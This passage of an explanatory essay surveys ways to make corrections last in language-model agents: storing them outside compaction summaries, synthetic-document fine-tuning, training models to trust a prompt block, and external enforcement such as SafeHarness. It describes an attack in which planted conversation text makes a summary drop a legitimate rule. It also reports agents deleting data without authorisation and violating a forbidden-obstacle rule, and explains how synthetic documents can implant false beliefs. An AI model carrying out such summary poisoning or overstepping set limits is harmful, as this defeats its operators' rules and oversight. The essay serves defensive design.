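A correction that exists only in the conversation survives compaction only if the summary includes it. The safest arrangement is to store the correction elsewhere and have the software insert it, word for word, after every compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that agents sometimes compact before the context is full, because models work less well with long contexts, so a correction can disappear well before the advertised limit.

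The stored entry should include the correction, its source and its status. For pandas, it might read: "In force for pandas 2.1.0 and later: the method that applies a function to every cell is `map`. Source: pandas release notes." The source lets the model or a later reader check the claim, and the version limits its scope. The status should be updated if somebody withdraws the correction, because otherwise the old entry could return after each summary and become a competing statement.

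Wang and colleagues propose a separate extractor that collects the user's standing instructions and keeps them apart from the summary of the task. But an extractor can also miss an instruction, and it requires another call to a model. Preserving an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model follows it, since some unauthorised deletions continued even when Wang and colleagues restated the instruction after compaction.

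An attacker may also try to remove a rule. Chen describes an attack in which text planted in the conversation biases the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule. An extractor that reads the same conversation might be vulnerable too, so rules that the programmer knows in advance are safer in a fixed file that neither summarization nor extraction can change.

Ordinary performance measures are unlikely to reveal that a summary has lost the stored entry. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens in models with million-token contexts, and task scores barely changed. The programmer therefore has to check the text the model receives after a summary, ideally by searching it automatically for the entry.

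### Changing the weights

If the model still writes `applymap` even when the correction comes directly before the request and the context contains no old code, the trained belief is too strong for the correction. Fuller documentation is worth trying first, since it helped considerably in tests by Ashik and colleagues. If that fails, someone with access to the weights can train the model further.

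One method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which properties of these documents affect how strongly a model believes the fact. The researchers started with documents that were vague, contradicted the intended account and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve one property at a time. Stating the fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more than making the documents look realistic or their sources look credible. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, particularly one that confronted the model with technical descriptions.

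For `map`, this suggests training on documents that plainly state the rename from `applymap`, all give the same version for it, and include real code. Documents about older versions should still use `applymap`, because the training will affect every later session, including work on old projects.

Testing only whether a model gives the new answer can overstate how completely a correction has removed the old belief. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then trained them further on the same sentences with different answers. The models switched to the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked whether a particular substance was the cure, they tended to confirm both the new answer and the old one.

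A model in this state could write `map` in every new file and still approve a colleague's `applymap` in code review. Davidson and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, which never stated that the old answer was wrong. Documents that say so might help, though the experiment didn't include any.

A weaker form of the problem appears in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a given position in the American charts in a given week. The models rejected random songs from the top ten more reliably than songs that had held the position a week earlier or later. They could also have been confusing neighbouring weeks, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

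Later training can also undo an update. When the researchers trained the small models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them lasted better. Testers should therefore ask the model at least two questions, "What is the method called?" and "Is it called `applymap`?", after any change to the weights and again after every later round of training.

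### Training a model to accept facts from its context

A company can't retrain a model for every renamed method. It could instead train the model once to treat facts in a designated part of the prompt as true, and then change those facts as needed.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested this idea. For each training fact, another model wrote documents that assumed the fact was true, and the researchers kept about 200 to 500 of them. They then trained the model to predict these documents with the fact stated in a marked block of the system prompt. For comparison, they trained 25 models the ordinary way, each on 10,000 documents about one fact, without the block.

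The trained model held facts from its prompt more firmly than the original model did, but it gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns. Models with a fact trained into their weights resisted better. For someone correcting pandas code, giving up the correction is a serious weakness if a user merely insists on the old name, but it would be right if the user produced evidence that the project runs on an old version. A useful model has to tell these cases apart, and a test of resistance to push-back alone doesn't measure whether it can.

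The method also makes a model more likely to accept false statements. If the programmer had written `mapcells` in the block, a model with this training would be more likely to use it as correct. The block therefore needs an owner who checks its contents and a way to keep text from users and retrieved documents out of it.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

None of these remedies is enough for the rule against touching the production database, because even a rare failure could be disastrous. The programmer should make this impossible, for example by not giving the agent a password for the database.

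*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot arm. A language model writes and runs the program that controls the arm, which has to move an object. The prompt forbids touching an obstacle. Without further safeguards, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra avoided the obstacle in only 34.4% of 320 simulated episodes, even though it mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning.

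SafeHarness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation. Before the arm moves, the agent must propose a route. A separate program rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, and the agent must then plan again. Another procedure picks a safe direction for grasping or releasing an object near the obstacle. With these checks, the agent avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of episodes, and its task success rate rose from 50.0% to 81.2%.

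Xu and colleagues argue that the design protects the constraint from a growing context, but they didn't vary the context length. They attribute the failures mainly to planning that gives the constraint too little priority. One of their comparisons suggests that the agent's habits contribute too. Adding a library of skills learned in scenes without obstacles lowered the avoidance rate from 50.6% to 19.4% when the obstacle was next to the target. The agent replayed a skill that had worked before, much as a coding model might reproduce a familiar pandas pattern.

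A check that only blocks or alters actions can interfere with the task. AEGIS, an earlier system, edits unsafe movements as a robot's control policy issues them. On tasks with two goals, it reduced the policy's success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. SafeHarness did better on the same tasks, perhaps because its agent could look for another route, but the two systems also use different models.

External checks cover only what someone has written into them. SafeHarness still hit the obstacle in about 8% of episodes, and its route check relies on approximate measurements of the scene. A filter that looks for the command to delete a database would miss a script that deletes it indirectly, so removing the agent's access is better than inspecting its commands. Logging blocked attempts is useful because a rising number would show that the model has stopped following the rule, even though the barrier still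 holds.

### Which requirements each remedy meets

Belief-revision theory gave five requirements for a lasting correction: the model accepts it, keeps it after reading irrelevant text, keeps it after unrelated surprises, becomes less confident in it only because of relevant evidence, and accepts what follows from it. No remedy has evidence that it meets all five. In the table, "untested" means that no experiment in this section measured the requirement.

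| Remedy | Acceptance | Irrelevant text | Unrelated surprises | Firmness | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating before each request | Only if a fresh copy works | Good evidence from counting, in one small model | Untested | No, influence can fade again between copies | Untested |
| Boosting attention | Improves in small models | Prompt's trace fades more slowly | Untested | Partly, through slower fading | Untested |
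| Rollback or a fresh session | Improves when old text was the cause | Untested | Untested | Untested | Improves, with fewer leftover assumptions |
| Storing the correction outside the summary | Unchanged | Prevents deletion but not dilution | Untested | Unchanged | Unchanged, though a stored source helps the model work them out |
| Changing the weights | New answer yes, rejection of the old one often no | Likely, since no correction in the context has to last | Untested | Resists push-back better than a fact in the prompt | Incomplete, since the model may still confirm the old answer |
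| Training to accept facts from the prompt | Better than plain prompting | Untested | Untested | Weak under repeated push-back | Untested |
| External enforcement | Not needed for the blocked action | Yes, for actions the check covers | Yes, for actions the check covers | Doesn't depend on the model's belief | Only those the check covers |
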